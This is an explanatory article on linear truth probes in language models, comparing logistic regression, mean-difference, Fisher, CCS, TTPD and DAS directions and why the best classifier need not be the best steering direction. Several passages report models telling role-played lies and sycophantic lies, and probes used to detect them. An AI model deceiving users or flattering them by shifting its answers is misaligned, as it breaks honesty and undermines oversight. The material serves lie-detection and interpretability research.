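# Logistic regression probes, mean differences and the causal effect of truth directions in language models

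## Truth probes and the difference between reading and using a feature

A truth probe is a classifier that predicts whether a statement is true from a language model's internal activity as it processes the statement. Most truth probes are linear, so each one defines a direction in the model's internal space, with true statements towards one end and false statements towards the other. Researchers use truth probes to study whether language models represent truth. Some also hope to use them to detect when a model produces text that its internal state represents as false.

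Different ways of fitting such a probe to labelled statements give different directions. These directions often classify statements about equally well but have very different effects when a researcher shifts the model's activity along them. In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) fitted two probes to the activity of LLaMA-2-13B, a 13-billion-parameter language model from Meta, on statements about cities. One probe used logistic regression, the standard statistical method for two-class problems. The other used the mean difference, which is the average activity for true statements minus the average for false ones. Both labelled statements on an unrelated topic, the meanings of Spanish words, with very similar accuracy. Marks and Tegmark then shifted the model's activity on false statements about Spanish words along each direction and measured how far its answers moved towards those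 it gives for true ones. Shifting along the mean difference closed 77% of that gap, compared with 13% for the logistic regression direction.

### Activations, directions and probes

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer, it represents each token as a list of numbers, or vector, called an activation. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, for example, has 32 layers and activations of 4,096 numbers. Truth probes mostly use activations from the residual stream, a running sum to which each layer adds a result computed from the current vector. Researchers usually take the activation at the last token of a statement, often the full stop. In these models, the activation at a token can depend only on that token and the ones before it, so only the last token's activation can contain information about the whole statement.

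An activation of 4,096 numbers is a point in a space of 4,096 dimensions. A model represents a feature linearly if a change in the feature moves the activation along one fixed direction in that space. If truth is such a feature, changing a statement from false to true while keeping everything else about it the same moves the activation along a vector θ.

A linear probe is meant to read the feature from a model's activations. It has a weight vector w and a bias b, and it labels a statement with activation x as true when w·x + b is positive. The dot product w·x measures how far x lies along w, and the probe uses nothing else about the activation. Probing methods differ in how they choose w from labelled examples.

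To find out whether the model depends on a direction, researchers have to change its activations while it runs. Steering replaces an activation x with x + αθ, where α sets the size of the push. If the model judges truth along θ, a large enough push should make it treat a false statement as true. Ablation replaces x with x − (u·x)u, where u is the direction scaled to length one, which sets every activation's component along that direction to zero. If the model's answers stay the same after ablation, either it was not relying on the direction or it had another way to get the same information.

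These experiments use a probe direction in two ways. The classifier takes its dot product with the activation, and the intervention adds it to the activation. The direction that classifies best may not work well for intervention.

### The statements, and what "truth" means

Marks and Tegmark made their datasets deliberately dull. Each follows one template and one topic, and covers facts that the models very likely know.

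| Dataset | True example | False example |
|---|---|---|
| `cities` | The city of Sevastopol is in Ukraine. | The city of Baghdad is in China. |
| `neg_cities` | The city of Paris is not in Australia. | The city of Paris is not in France. |
| `sp_en_trans` | The Spanish word 'imaginar' means 'to imagine'. | The Spanish word 'silla' means 'neighbor'. |
| `neg_sp_en_trans` | The Spanish word 'nariz' does not mean 'giraffe'. | The Spanish word 'carne' does not mean 'meat'. |
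| `larger_than` | Eighty-one is larger than fifty-four. | Sixty-one is larger than seventy-four. |
| `smaller_than` | Fifty-four is smaller than eighty-one. | Seventy-four is smaller than sixty-one. |

Marks and Tegmark tried to remove shortcuts from their datasets. In `cities`, for example, they drew the false countries with the same frequencies as the true ones, so a statement ending in "China" is no more likely to be true than any other.

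The negated sets address a larger worry, that a probe might detect whether a text is plausible rather than whether it is true. In the plain sets, the log probability that LLaMA-2-70B assigns to a statement correlates with the statement's truth at .85 for `cities` and .95 for `sp_en_trans`. In the negated sets, the correlations are −.63 and −.89, because the model gives "France" as the most likely country to follow "The city of Paris is not in". A probe for plausibility should therefore do well on `cities` and badly on `neg_cities`. Marks and Tegmark checked this by fitting probes to nonfactual text that ended in either the most likely or the hundredth most likely token. Those probes did worse than chance on some of the truth datasets, especially where truth and probability diverge.

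"Truth" here means the factuality of simple declarative statements. It does not cover honesty, since a model can be dishonest about an opinion ("I like that plan") that has no factual truth value. It also excludes compliance, since a model that answers "Paris is in Egypt" when asked for a wrong answer has complied, but the statement is still false. Marks and Tegmark also leave out correct question answering, because a question followed by the word "France" is not a statement. Their data cannot separate truth from similar properties such as "widely believed" or "uncontroversial", because these coincide with truth on statements this simple.

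### Decoding a feature, using it, and using this direction

If a probe labels new statements correctly 95% of the time, this supports the claim that truth can be decoded from the model's activations. It does not show that the model uses this information when it answers. Even if the model does use it, it may not do so along the probe's direction, because many directions can separate the activations for true statements from those for false ones.

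Decodability is the easiest of these claims to establish, but it still needs a control, because a flexible enough classifier can find patterns in noise. In *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave Llama-3.1-8B random weights and fitted four kinds of probe to its activations. They scored the probes by AUROC, the chance that a probe ranks a random true statement above a random false one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The probes scored between 0.50 and 0.58 with random weights, and all four scored 1.0 with the trained weights. The structure that the probes find therefore comes from the model's training, not from the probes themselves.

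A probe can decode information that the model doesn't use. In *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked* (2026), a study of Minerva-7B, a linear probe distinguished true premises from false ones with an accuracy of 0.77. Ablating the probe's direction restored the right answer in none of 25 prompts where the model was suppressing it, while ablating a direction tied to the wrong answer's token restored it in 11. The comparison is a little unfair to the probe, because removing a token's own direction is about the most direct way to stop a model from producing that token, but the probe's result is still poor.

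That result could mean either that the model does not use the feature or that the probe found the wrong direction for it. Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026), in *Pretty Linear Liars*, studied the birth years of named people in Llama-2-7B. Earlier work had already shown that some direction for this feature changes the model's answer, so the second explanation must be at least partly right in this case. Emneby and colleagues fitted an ordinary least-squares probe and replaced one person's value along its direction with another's. A successful swap would make the model answer with the second person's decade. The squared error stayed at 13.7, the same as with no intervention, even though this probe had the lowest decoding error of the methods they compared. A direction fitted to the outcomes of such swaps cut the error to 6.4. The experiment concerned birth years rather than truth values, but it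 shows that an intervention can fail because the probe found the wrong direction.

### How truth probing began

*Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) traces the technique to image recognition, where Alain and Bengio trained linear classifiers on the activations of vision networks. Azaria and Mitchell (2023) trained a small neural network to classify truthfulness from a language model's activations. Burns and colleagues (2023) used pairs of statements with opposite truth values instead of labels, and looked for a direction along which the two statements in each pair lie far apart. Li and colleagues (2023) fitted a logistic regression probe to every attention head (the components that carry information between tokens). They used the probes' accuracy as a guide to where an intervention would work, and shifted the activations in the heads with the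 most accurate probes to draw more truthful answers from the model.

Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) found that the probes of Azaria and Mitchell fail on statements containing the word "not". Marks and Tegmark suggested that such probes may have found a feature that merely accompanies truth in the training data, such as "close association". Because Beijing and China are closely associated, a probe for this feature would label both "Beijing is in China" and "Beijing is not in China" as true. To cancel out such features, they trained on statements together with their opposites. Bürger and colleagues (2024) argued instead that truth occupies two dimensions, with one direction along which true and false statements separate the same way whether or not they contain "not", and another along which "not" swaps the labels.

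### How consistent are truth directions?

If a model represents truth along a single direction, a probe fitted to one type of statement should work on others. Bao and colleagues tested this for negation in eight Llama models. They trained probes on affirmative statements about six topics, tested them on the negated versions, and counted a topic as a success if the AUROC exceeded 0.5. The probes succeeded on no topics in Llama-2-7B, four each in Llama-2-13B and Llama-3.1-8B, five in Llama-3.1-70B, and all six in Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. From Llama-2-13B-Chat upwards, the choice of probe made a negligible difference to these scores.

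Bao and colleagues take this as a reply to Levinstein and Herrmann, arguing that the inconsistency is confined to weak models and that simple probes suffice when a model has a consistent truth direction. The trend is suggestive, but the test is lenient, since a probe only has to beat guessing. They also probe each model at a single layer, and the choice of layer matters.

Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, fitted probes at every layer of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. From layer 4 the `cities` probe was nearly perfect on its own topic, but in layers 4 to 10 its AUROC on the negated statements was close to 0, meaning that it consistently ranked false statements above true ones. By the middle layers, probes trained the same way classified both kinds of statement well. Poulis and colleagues also measured how much of the truth-related variation falls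 along each of Bürger's two directions. At layer 7, the direction that flips with negation accounted for about 0.38 and the general direction for about 0.1. At layer 12, the layer that Bürger and colleagues had studied, each accounted for about 0.33, and in later layers the general direction accounted for more. On this reading, the two-dimensional picture describes an intermediate stage in the model's computation of whether a sentence is true. Bao and colleagues also probed Llama-3.1-8B at layer 12, so some of its failures on negation may reflect the choice of layer rather than what the model can represent.

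Negation is a mild test of whether a probe transfers. Poulis and colleagues found that putting the question "Is the following correct?" before simple factual statements made the resulting probe directions almost orthogonal to the ones fitted without it. Probes also failed to transfer to harder tasks. A probe trained on statements that involve counting over two cities scored only 0.57 on statements that involve counting over five, although a probe trained on the harder statements reached 0.82.

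The least encouraging results come from work on whether a model's answer is correct, which is outside the narrow sense of truth above. Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks*, found that probe directions for different tasks are roughly at right angles, and that training on a mixture of tasks does not fix poor performance on a task left out of training. *Correctness Is a Direction* (2026) reports much the same for five small models, where no two task directions had a cosine above 0.31 (1 would mean identical directions, and 0 a right angle).

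Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, think people have read too much into such figures. In Llama-3.3-70B, probes transferred well among definitional, empirical, logical, fictional and ethical truths, but scored about 0.55 on sycophantic lies, where the model changes its answer to suit the user. A probe trained on all the domains together did well on every one of them, so there is a direction that works for them all, even though training on one domain does not find it. This is compatible with the failure that Azizian and colleagues report, because they held the target task out of training, and a shared direction can be hard to find without examples from every domain.

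The angles between probes are also poor evidence. Activations in this model vary appreciably along fewer than 100 of its 8,192 dimensions, so two probes can differ greatly along the others without changing any classifications. The ordinary cosine between probe directions explained 56% of the variance in how well probes transferred, while a cosine that weights each dimension by how much the activations vary along it explained 98%.

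Another objection is that true and false may not be the only options. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2025), in *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, tested 16 models and included statements about invented things, such as a city called Staakess in a country called Marbate. They conclude that common probes do not give a reliable and transferable direction, and that the models encode a third signal distinct from both true and false. *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (2026) found that, in small models, a single axis does worse relative to a full linear probe as the number of facts the model cannot produce grows. Both results suggest that a single direction captures truth mainly for statements about facts the model has learned, which are the kind of statements in the `cities` and `sp_en_trans` datasets.

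Nearly all of this evidence concerns decoding. Bao and colleagues say they did not test whether models use the directions they found. Ying and colleagues ran a steering test on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with factual questions. Steering with the direction that could be used to read truth across every domain cut the log-probability advantage of right answers over wrong ones by 0.07 on average, while directions specific to one domain raised it by 0.05. Both effects are small. Because the directions came from repeatedly fitting classifiers, the test cannot show whether a mean difference over the same domains would have steered better.

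## How each linear method chooses its direction

Most probing methods start from the activations x₁, …, xₙ of n statements, each with a label yᵢ that is 1 if the statement is true and 0 if it is false. The mean activation is μ⁺ for the true statements and μ⁻ for the false ones. Logistic regression, the mean difference and the Fisher discriminant all use this data and differ only in how they compute a direction from it.

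### Logistic regression

Logistic regression converts the score w·x + b into a probability that the statement is true, p = σ(w·x + b), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). The score is therefore the log-odds of truth. A score of 0 means even odds, and a score of 2 means odds of about 7 to 1. The loss on one statement is

ℓ = −y log p − (1 − y) log(1 − p),

which is −log p for a true statement and −log(1 − p) for a false one. Giving the correct label a probability of 0.9 costs 0.11, while giving it 0.1 costs 2.30. The method looks for the w and b that minimise L, the average of ℓ over the training statements. No formula gives the minimum directly, so an optimiser approaches it step by step, using the gradient:

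∂L/∂w = average of (pᵢ − yᵢ)xᵢ

∂L/∂b = average of (pᵢ − yᵢ)

During training, logistic regression weights each activation in proportion to the probe's current error on it. If p is the predicted probability that a statement is true, a true statement with p = 0.4 gets sixty times the weight of one with p = 0.99, which barely affects the probe direction w. The final direction therefore depends mostly on statements close to the decision boundary or on the wrong side of it.

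The first step of gradient descent is an exception, because it moves w exactly along the mean difference if w and b start at zero and there are equal numbers of true and false statements. Every p is then ½, and the gradient with respect to w is −(μ⁺ − μ⁻)/4. Later steps turn away from the mean difference where that lowers the loss.

The bias b determines where along w the boundary between "true" and "false" falls. Changing b after fitting does not change w, but fitting b and w together can affect w. Marks and Tegmark wanted only directions, so they subtracted the mean from their activations and fitted probes without a bias. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) does use the boundary, to decide which tokens need steering.

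Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, suggest that fitting the bias and direction together harms the direction. They tested probes on lies that Llama-3-8B-Instruct told in role-playing scenarios, such as an estate agent hiding a termite problem. The logistic regression direction separated lies from truthful replies with an AUROC of about 0.86, compared with about 1.00 for a direction fitted before the bias. However, the separately fitted bias transferred badly. With it, the probe classified about 200 false statements in `cities` as true, even though the direction ranked the true and false statements perfectly. Joint fitting is a plausible explanation for the lower AUROC, but the two directions were also fitted with different losses, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the bias.

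Most researchers add an L2 penalty, (λ/2)‖w‖², to the loss, which discourages long weight vectors by adding λw to the gradient. Without the penalty, no finite w minimizes the loss if a hyperplane separates the two classes perfectly, because doubling that hyperplane's w makes every prediction more confident and lowers the loss. Such a hyperplane almost always exists when there are more dimensions (4,096 in Llama-3-8B) than statements (1,496 in `cities`). Gradient descent then keeps lengthening w, while the direction of w approaches that of the maximum-margin separator, the boundary that lies as far as possible from the nearest statements on each side.

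A penalty keeps the weights finite, and a larger penalty coefficient λ also turns the direction towards the mean difference. The penalty's strength depends on the units of the activations, so researchers often standardise them first. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* rescales each coordinate to zero mean and unit variance and sets λ = 10. The resulting weights apply to the rescaled coordinates, and dividing each weight by its coordinate's standard deviation gives the equivalent weights for the original activations.

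### The mean difference

The mean difference is δ = μ⁺ − μ⁻. Computing it involves no loss function, optimiser or penalty, and each true statement contributes equally to μ⁺, however easy it is to classify.

Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, point out that, of all directions of length one, δ/‖δ‖ separates the two class means the most. The formula does not account for how widely the statements in each class scatter around their mean.

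If the statements come in matched pairs, δ is also the average difference within a pair, so anything the two members share cancels. Contrastive activation addition, a common steering method, uses a vector in the same direction, though its length may differ. To classify statements with δ, one subtracts the overall mean from the activations and checks the sign of δ·x. Bürger and colleagues chose the threshold by fitting logistic regression to the single number δ·x, which moves the boundary without rotating it.

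### The Fisher discriminant

Two class means can lie far apart and still separate the statements poorly, if the scores within each class spread widely. The Fisher discriminant takes this spread into account through the within-class covariance Σ. To compute Σ, one subtracts from each activation the mean of its own class and takes the covariance matrix of what remains. For a weight vector w, the scores then have a gap between class means of w·δ and a variance within each class of w·Σw. The method maximises

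(w·δ)² / (w·Σw).

Setting the derivative to zero gives Σw ∝ δ, so the solution is w = Σ⁻¹δ, up to its length.

Suppose activations had only two coordinates, with δ = (1, 0), and that within each class both coordinates had variance 1 and their correlation was 0.8. The ratio is 1 along δ and 2.78 along the Fisher discriminant, which is (2.78, −2.22). The second coordinate has the same mean for true and false statements, so it gives no information about truth on its own. It gets a large negative weight because it shares most of its noise with the first coordinate, and subtracting it removes some of that noise from the score.

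Whitening gives another way to see the same formula. Let W = Σ^(−1/2) and replace every activation x with Wx. Within each class, the new coordinates are uncorrelated and all have variance 1, so the two clouds of points have no long or short axes. In this space there is no noise to cancel, and the best direction for separating the classes is simply the line between their means, Wδ. The score along it is

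(Wδ)·(Wx) = δ·Σ⁻¹x,

which is the Fisher score. The Fisher discriminant is therefore what the mean difference becomes if one whitens the activations first. If Σ is already a multiple of the identity matrix, whitening changes only the scale and the two directions coincide. *High-Dimensional Random Projection for Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026) extends this to the approximate case: the two stay strongly correlated as long as the spread within classes is not extremely uneven.

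Σ is hard to estimate in practice. For Llama-3-8B it is a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, and 1,496 statements are too few to determine it. The estimate has no inverse, so researchers usually have to modify it, for instance by adding a small multiple of the identity matrix, as Sadeghi and Becker do.

### Why logistic regression finds the Fisher discriminant

Logistic regression never computes a covariance matrix. Under idealised conditions it nevertheless arrives at Σ⁻¹δ. Suppose that the true activations follow a Gaussian distribution with mean μ⁺ and covariance Σ, and that the false ones follow a Gaussian with mean μ⁻ and the same covariance. Let π be the share of true statements. By Bayes' rule, the log-odds that a statement with activation x is true are

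log(π/(1 − π)) − ½(x − μ⁺)·Σ⁻¹(x − μ⁺) + ½(x − μ⁻)·Σ⁻¹(x − μ⁻).

Both squared terms contain x·Σ⁻¹x, with opposite signs, and because the classes share Σ these parts cancel. The rest is linear in x:

(Σ⁻¹δ)·x − ½δ·Σ⁻¹(μ⁺ + μ⁻) + log(π/(1 − π)).

The correct log-odds therefore have the form w·x + b, with w = Σ⁻¹δ and the remaining terms as b. At any x, the expected logistic loss is smallest when the predicted probability equals the true one. Logistic regression can match the true probability at every x by choosing this w and b, and no other choice works if Σ has an inverse. With unlimited data and no penalty, it therefore returns the Fisher discriminant and fixes both its direction and its length.

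Marks and Tegmark state this result as a theorem in an appendix, but restrict the search to weight vectors of length one. (Their printed formula also minimises the log likelihood instead of maximising it.) Fixing the length can change which direction logistic regression chooses, because the length of w controls how confident the probabilities are. When that confidence is wrong, changing the direction can lower the loss.

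To see how, take their set-up, in which the two classes have means θ and −θ, so that δ = 2θ. The scores of true statements then have mean w·θ and variance w·Σw. The expected loss falls as this mean rises and grows with the variance. Minimising it over vectors of length one leads to the condition

−aθ + cΣw + κw = 0,

where a and c are positive and κ comes from the constraint. Its solution is proportional to (Σ + kI)⁻¹θ, with k = κ/c and I the identity matrix. This generally points along Σ⁻¹θ only if k is zero, which requires the unconstrained solution, 2Σ⁻¹θ, to have length one by coincidence. If the activations are numerically very small, every probability stays near ½ and the loss is almost a straight-line function of the score. The best unit vector is then the one closest to θ, which is the mean difference. In the two-coordinate example above, the Fisher discriminant lies about 39° from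 the mean difference, and the best vector of length one lies about 29° from it.

The error in the proof is in the step that whitens the activations. Whitening turns the sphere of unit vectors into an ellipsoid, so the unit-length constraint on w then allows different lengths in different directions. The theorem holds without the constraint, and one can still scale w to length one after the fit.

Logistic regression's direction matches Σ⁻¹δ under idealised conditions, but a probe trained on 1,496 statements may end up some way from it. If the two classes have different covariances, the squared terms do not cancel, so a linear probe can only approximate the log-odds. If a lightly penalised probe is trained on fewer statements than it has dimensions, its direction tends towards the maximum-margin separator instead. For this reason, Sadeghi and Becker limit their conclusions to directions they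 computed by formula.

The logistic regression direction may also end up close to δ. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* compared logistic regression with the mean difference for two traits in a Llama and a Qwen model. For compassion, the average cosine across layers was 0.99 in Llama and 0.98 in Qwen. For honesty, it was 0.94 in Llama and 0.80 in Qwen. The paper attributes the low value to greater overlap between the honest and dishonest activations in Qwen. In the Gaussian case, an uneven covariance would have this effect, but overlap alone would not, because moving the two means closer together along the same line leaves the direction of Σ⁻¹δ unchanged. Penalised fits to limited data could behave differently, so the paper's explanation may be right for its probes.

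### How Marks and Tegmark use both directions

Marks and Tegmark use the name "mass-mean probe" for two classifiers. They classify with σ(δ·Σ⁻¹x), the Fisher discriminant, when the test statements come from the same dataset as the training statements, and with σ(δ·x) otherwise. They omit Σ⁻¹ for other datasets because Σ describes how activations vary in one particular dataset. Correcting for the variation among city statements should help on more city statements, but the same correction may be wrong for statements about Spanish words.

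They always use δ for interventions because they treat it as the candidate for the direction along which the model represents truth. They treat Σ⁻¹ as an adjustment that tilts the decision boundary to fit the data. Logistic regression returns a single vector for both classification and intervention, even though activations need not move along that vector when truth changes.

A mass-mean probe's accuracy on its own training topic is the accuracy of Σ⁻¹δ, a vector that they never added to the model's activations. Their main comparison, from `cities` to `sp_en_trans`, doesn't have this mismatch, because they used plain δ both to classify the Spanish statements and to intervene on them.

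### Methods with other inputs or objectives

**Contrast-consistent search (CCS)** needs no truth labels. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, formed their contrast pairs by answering each yes-no question once with "Yes" and once with "No". They subtracted the mean of all the "Yes" activations from each "Yes" activation and did the same for "No". Otherwise the probe could simply detect the last word. They then fitted p = σ(θ·x + b) to minimise the average of

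[p(yes) − (1 − p(no))]² + min{p(yes), p(no)}².

The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to one. A probe that always outputs ½ would meet this condition, so the second term pushes one of the two probabilities toward zero. Swapping "true" and "false" throughout leaves the loss unchanged, so CCS does not determine which end of its direction means "true". Burns and colleagues scored both options and reported the better one. CCS averaged 71.2% accuracy over five models and ten datasets, compared with 83.7% for logistic regression with labels.

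The more serious objection is that features other than truth also have this structure. *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (2023) proves that arbitrary features can satisfy the CCS loss equally well, and in its experiments CCS picked out other prominent features instead of knowledge. A low loss is therefore weak evidence that a CCS direction represents truth.

**Principal-component methods** also work with pairs. In *Representation Engineering*, Zou, Phan and colleagues (2023) put each text into a prompt that asks the model to consider how much of a concept, such as truthfulness, the text contains, and then collect the activations. *Representation Engineering for Large-Language Models* (2025), a survey, describes the next step as subtracting the activations in each pair and taking the first principal component of the differences, which is the axis along which they vary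 most. Zou and colleagues call the result a reading vector. If the pairs come in random order, the average difference is close to zero, but the differences still vary most along this axis, so the method doesn't need labels. However, the axis has no sign, and it follows whatever varies most between the members of a pair, whether or not that is truth.

**Training of Truth and Polarity Direction (TTPD)** adds a label for negation. Bürger and colleagues write τ = 1 for true and −1 for false statements, and q = 1 for affirmative and −1 for negated ones. They then approximate each activation as

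x ≈ m + τt_G + τq t_P,

where m is the mean activation of the statement's dataset, t_G is the general truth direction and t_P is the one that flips with negation. Least squares gives both in closed form. With equal numbers of true and false statements and of affirmative and negated ones, t_G is proportional to the sum of two mean differences, one from the affirmative statements and one from the negated ones. It is a mean difference with the effect of negation averaged out.

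Bürger and colleagues build the TTPD classifier by using logistic regression to find a direction that separates affirmative from negated statements, projecting the activations onto that direction and t_G, and fitting a second logistic regression to the two resulting numbers. On topics outside the training data, TTPD classified 93.9% of statements correctly, compared with 94.6% for logistic regression and 92.2% for the mean difference. On the role-playing lies, TTPD reached 93.8%, the mean difference 90.5% and logistic regression 79%. That test had only 104 clear-cut replies, and the logistic regression figure varied by 8 points between training runs.

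Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad describe TTPD as finding the truth direction with a regression that predicts labels from activations, whereas Bürger and colleagues predict activations from labels. Predicting two-class labels by least squares gives the Fisher discriminant, up to its length, whenever the covariance has an inverse. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad's version therefore gives a direction close to Σ⁻¹δ, while the original gives one close to δ.

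**Distributed alignment search (DAS)** fits a direction to the model's behaviour. It relies on interchange interventions, the kind of swap that Emneby and colleagues performed on birth years. For a unit vector u and the activations x and x′ of two inputs, the swap is

x → x + (u·x′ − u·x)u.

If u represents truth, replacing a false statement's value along u with the value from a true statement should make the model label the false statement as true. DAS measures the loss between the model's output and this expected output, and adjusts u by gradient descent while the model's weights stay fixed. This needs much more compute than the other methods because every step runs the model. Since DAS selects u for its causal effect, a large effect on the training inputs is expected, and the informative test is on inputs outside the training data.

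| Method | Input | Criterion | Direction returned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | Activations with truth labels | Lowest logistic loss, usually with an L2 penalty | w; equals Σ⁻¹δ in the Gaussian case |
| Mean difference | Activations with truth labels | None | δ = μ⁺ − μ⁻ |
| Fisher discriminant | Activations with truth labels | Largest gap between means relative to spread within classes | Σ⁻¹δ |
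| CCS | Contrast pairs without labels | Consistent and confident probabilities | θ, with unknown sign |
| Principal components | Pairs, labels optional | Largest variance of the differences | First component, with unknown sign |
| TTPD | Activations with truth and negation labels | Smallest squared error in predicting activations | t_G |
| DAS | Pairs of inputs with expected outputs | Lowest loss on the model's output after a swap | u |

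## Why logistic regression points away from the direction in which activations move

With unlimited Gaussian data, logistic regression returns Σ⁻¹δ. This points the same way as δ only if δ is an eigenvector of Σ, meaning that Σ stretches δ without turning it. Marks and Tegmark explain that this condition usually fails in a language model because the model also represents many other features, and some of their directions overlap with the truth direction.

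### Interference

Suppose a model represents truth along a direction θ_t and some other feature f, such as the size of the city in the statement, along θ_f. Suppose f is independent of truth, so true and false statements have the same distribution of f. If θ_f is at right angles to θ_t, changes in f don't affect the activation's component along θ_t. If the directions aren't at right angles, f also shifts the activation along θ_t, so a probe along θ_t measures truth plus a multiple of f, which is noise because f is independent of truth.

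Marks and Tegmark call this overlap "interference", a term they take from Elhage and colleagues (2022), whose superposition hypothesis holds that networks represent more features than they have dimensions. If so, the features cannot all be at right angles to each other, and overlaps of this kind may be common.

A classifier can reduce the noise by tilting its weight vector away from θ_f. The tilt also loses some of the signal from truth, but this is worthwhile if f varies a lot. The mean difference doesn't tilt, because f has the same average in both classes and cancels in the subtraction. (It doesn't cancel if f is correlated with truth, which is a separate problem.)

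### A worked example

The following example has two coordinates, and its numbers are made up for easy arithmetic rather than taken from a model or a paper. Each activation is

x = yθ_t + fθ_f + noise,

where y is 1 for true statements and −1 for false ones, and the two are equally common. The directions are θ_t = (1, 0) and θ_f = (0.6, 0.8), which are 53° apart. Both f and the noise are Gaussian with mean zero. The variance of f is 4, and the noise has variance 0.25 in every direction.

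The class means are (1, 0) and (−1, 0), so δ = (2, 0). Within each class, activations vary because of f and the noise, which gives

Σ = 4 × [[0.36, 0.48], [0.48, 0.64]] + 0.25 × [[1, 0], [0, 1]] = [[1.69, 1.92], [1.92, 2.81]].

The determinant of Σ is 1.0625, so its inverse is [[2.81, −1.92], [−1.92, 1.69]]/1.0625. Multiplying the inverse by δ gives a Fisher discriminant proportional to (2.81, −1.92), which is 34.3° from the truth direction, on the side away from θ_f.

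For any weight vector w of length one, the score w·x has mean w·θ_t for true statements and −w·θ_t for false ones. Its variance, w·Σw, is the sum of contributions from f and the noise. With a threshold of zero, the share of correct labels is Φ(w·θ_t/√(w·Σw)), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution.

| Direction | Angle from truth | Signal, w·θ_t | Variance from f | Variance from noise | Accuracy |
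|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean difference, (1, 0) | 0° | 1.00 | 1.44 | 0.25 | 77.9% |
| Fisher discriminant, (0.826, −0.564) | 34.3° | 0.83 | 0.01 | 0.25 | 94.8% |
| At right angles to θ_f, (0.8, −0.6) | 36.9° | 0.80 | 0.00 | 0.25 | 94.5% |

The Fisher discriminant loses 17% of the signal and removes almost all of the variance due to f. Tilting the direction a little further would remove the rest, but the extra loss of signal would outweigh the gain.

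For one interfering feature with a direction of length one, the Fisher discriminant is proportional to

θ_t − cθ_f, with c = (θ_t·θ_f) × s²/(s² + σ²),

where s² is the variance of f and σ² is the variance of the noise. The coefficient c is 0.56 in the example. It is zero if the two directions are at right angles or if f does not vary. If f had a variance of 1 instead of 4, the angle would be 28.3°.

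The best classifier in this example is far more accurate than δ, but a change in truth moves the activations only along δ. A step of length one along the Fisher discriminant equals 1.25θ_t − 0.71θ_f, so it moves the activation as if the statement had become truer and its value of f had fallen. If f were the size of the city, the step would also shift the activation toward that of a smaller city.

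### Filters and patterns

Neuroscientists have had the same problem. In *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging* (2013), Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues criticise the habit of training a linear classifier on brain recordings and treating its large weights as a map of where a mental process takes place. Such a map could mislead a surgeon about where to cut.

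Their simplest example has two sensors. One records a signal plus the patient's heartbeat, and the other records only the heartbeat. Subtracting the second from the first recovers the signal perfectly, so the best weights are (1, −1), even though the second sensor contains no signal. In another example, the best classifier gives twice as much weight to an uninformative sensor as to an informative one. The correlation with the class is 0.83 for the informative sensor, 0.04 for the uninformative sensor, and 0.92 for the weighted combination.

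Haufe and colleagues distinguish a filter from a pattern. The pattern a describes how the data change with a signal s, as in x = as + ε, where ε is noise, meaning everything other than the signal. The filter w estimates the signal from the data, as ŝ = w·x. The filter has to suppress ε as well as amplify s, and suppressing ε turns w away from a. The filter's weights therefore depend on both the signal and the noise, and nobody can separate the two by looking at the weights alone.

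They also prove that each filter has exactly one corresponding pattern. Take x to have mean zero and require that the remainder ε be uncorrelated with the estimate ŝ. The covariance of x with ŝ is then a × Var(ŝ). It is also Σₓw, where Σₓ is the covariance of all the activations with both classes pooled. Therefore

a = Σₓw / Var(ŝ).

The pattern is the filter multiplied by the covariance, up to its length. Applied to the Fisher discriminant, this gives the mean difference. If π is the share of true statements, pooling the classes adds the spread between their means to the covariance, so Σₓ = Σ + π(1 − π)δδᵀ. Sadeghi and Becker use this to show that

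ΣₓΣ⁻¹δ = (1 + π(1 − π) δ·Σ⁻¹δ) δ,

which is a positive number times δ. In the example, Σₓ is [[2.69, 1.92], [1.92, 2.81]], and multiplying it by (2.81, −1.92) gives (3.87, 0). The best classifier is 34.3° from the truth direction, but its pattern lies exactly along it.

A single filter is proportional to its pattern when it is an eigenvector of Σₓ. This can happen even when the channels (here, the coordinates of an activation) are correlated, so Haufe and colleagues are not quite right that filters and patterns are proportional only if the channels are uncorrelated. Uncorrelated coordinates guarantee proportionality only if they also have equal variances. In the worked example, though, the correlations do cause the tilt. Shuffling each coordinate separately among the statements of a class would leave the class means the same but make the off-diagonal entries of Σ zero, and the Fisher discriminant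 would then lie along δ.

Brain researchers use the formula to correct their decoder weights. *Spatiotemporal Decoding of Explore-Exploit Decisions in the Human Brain*, for instance, multiplies the weights by the covariance of the recordings because raw weights are also assigned to sources that only help to cancel correlated noise. The same correction would have limited benefit for a truth probe. If the probe is exactly the Fisher discriminant, the correction returns δ, which is easier to compute directly. If the probe has picked up something other than truth, the correction returns the pattern for that instead, because, as Haufe and colleagues point out, a pattern can be no more correct than the filter used to compute it.

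### When the classes are perfectly separable

The argument so far assumes a probe with unlimited data. With fewer statements than dimensions and no penalty, gradient descent instead turns the probe towards the maximum-margin separator. Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, proved this and showed that the length of w grows roughly as the logarithm of the number of steps. The separator is

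ŵ = the shortest w for which yᵢ(w·xᵢ) ≥ 1 for every example i,

with labels yᵢ of 1 and −1. It depends only on the examples closest to the boundary.

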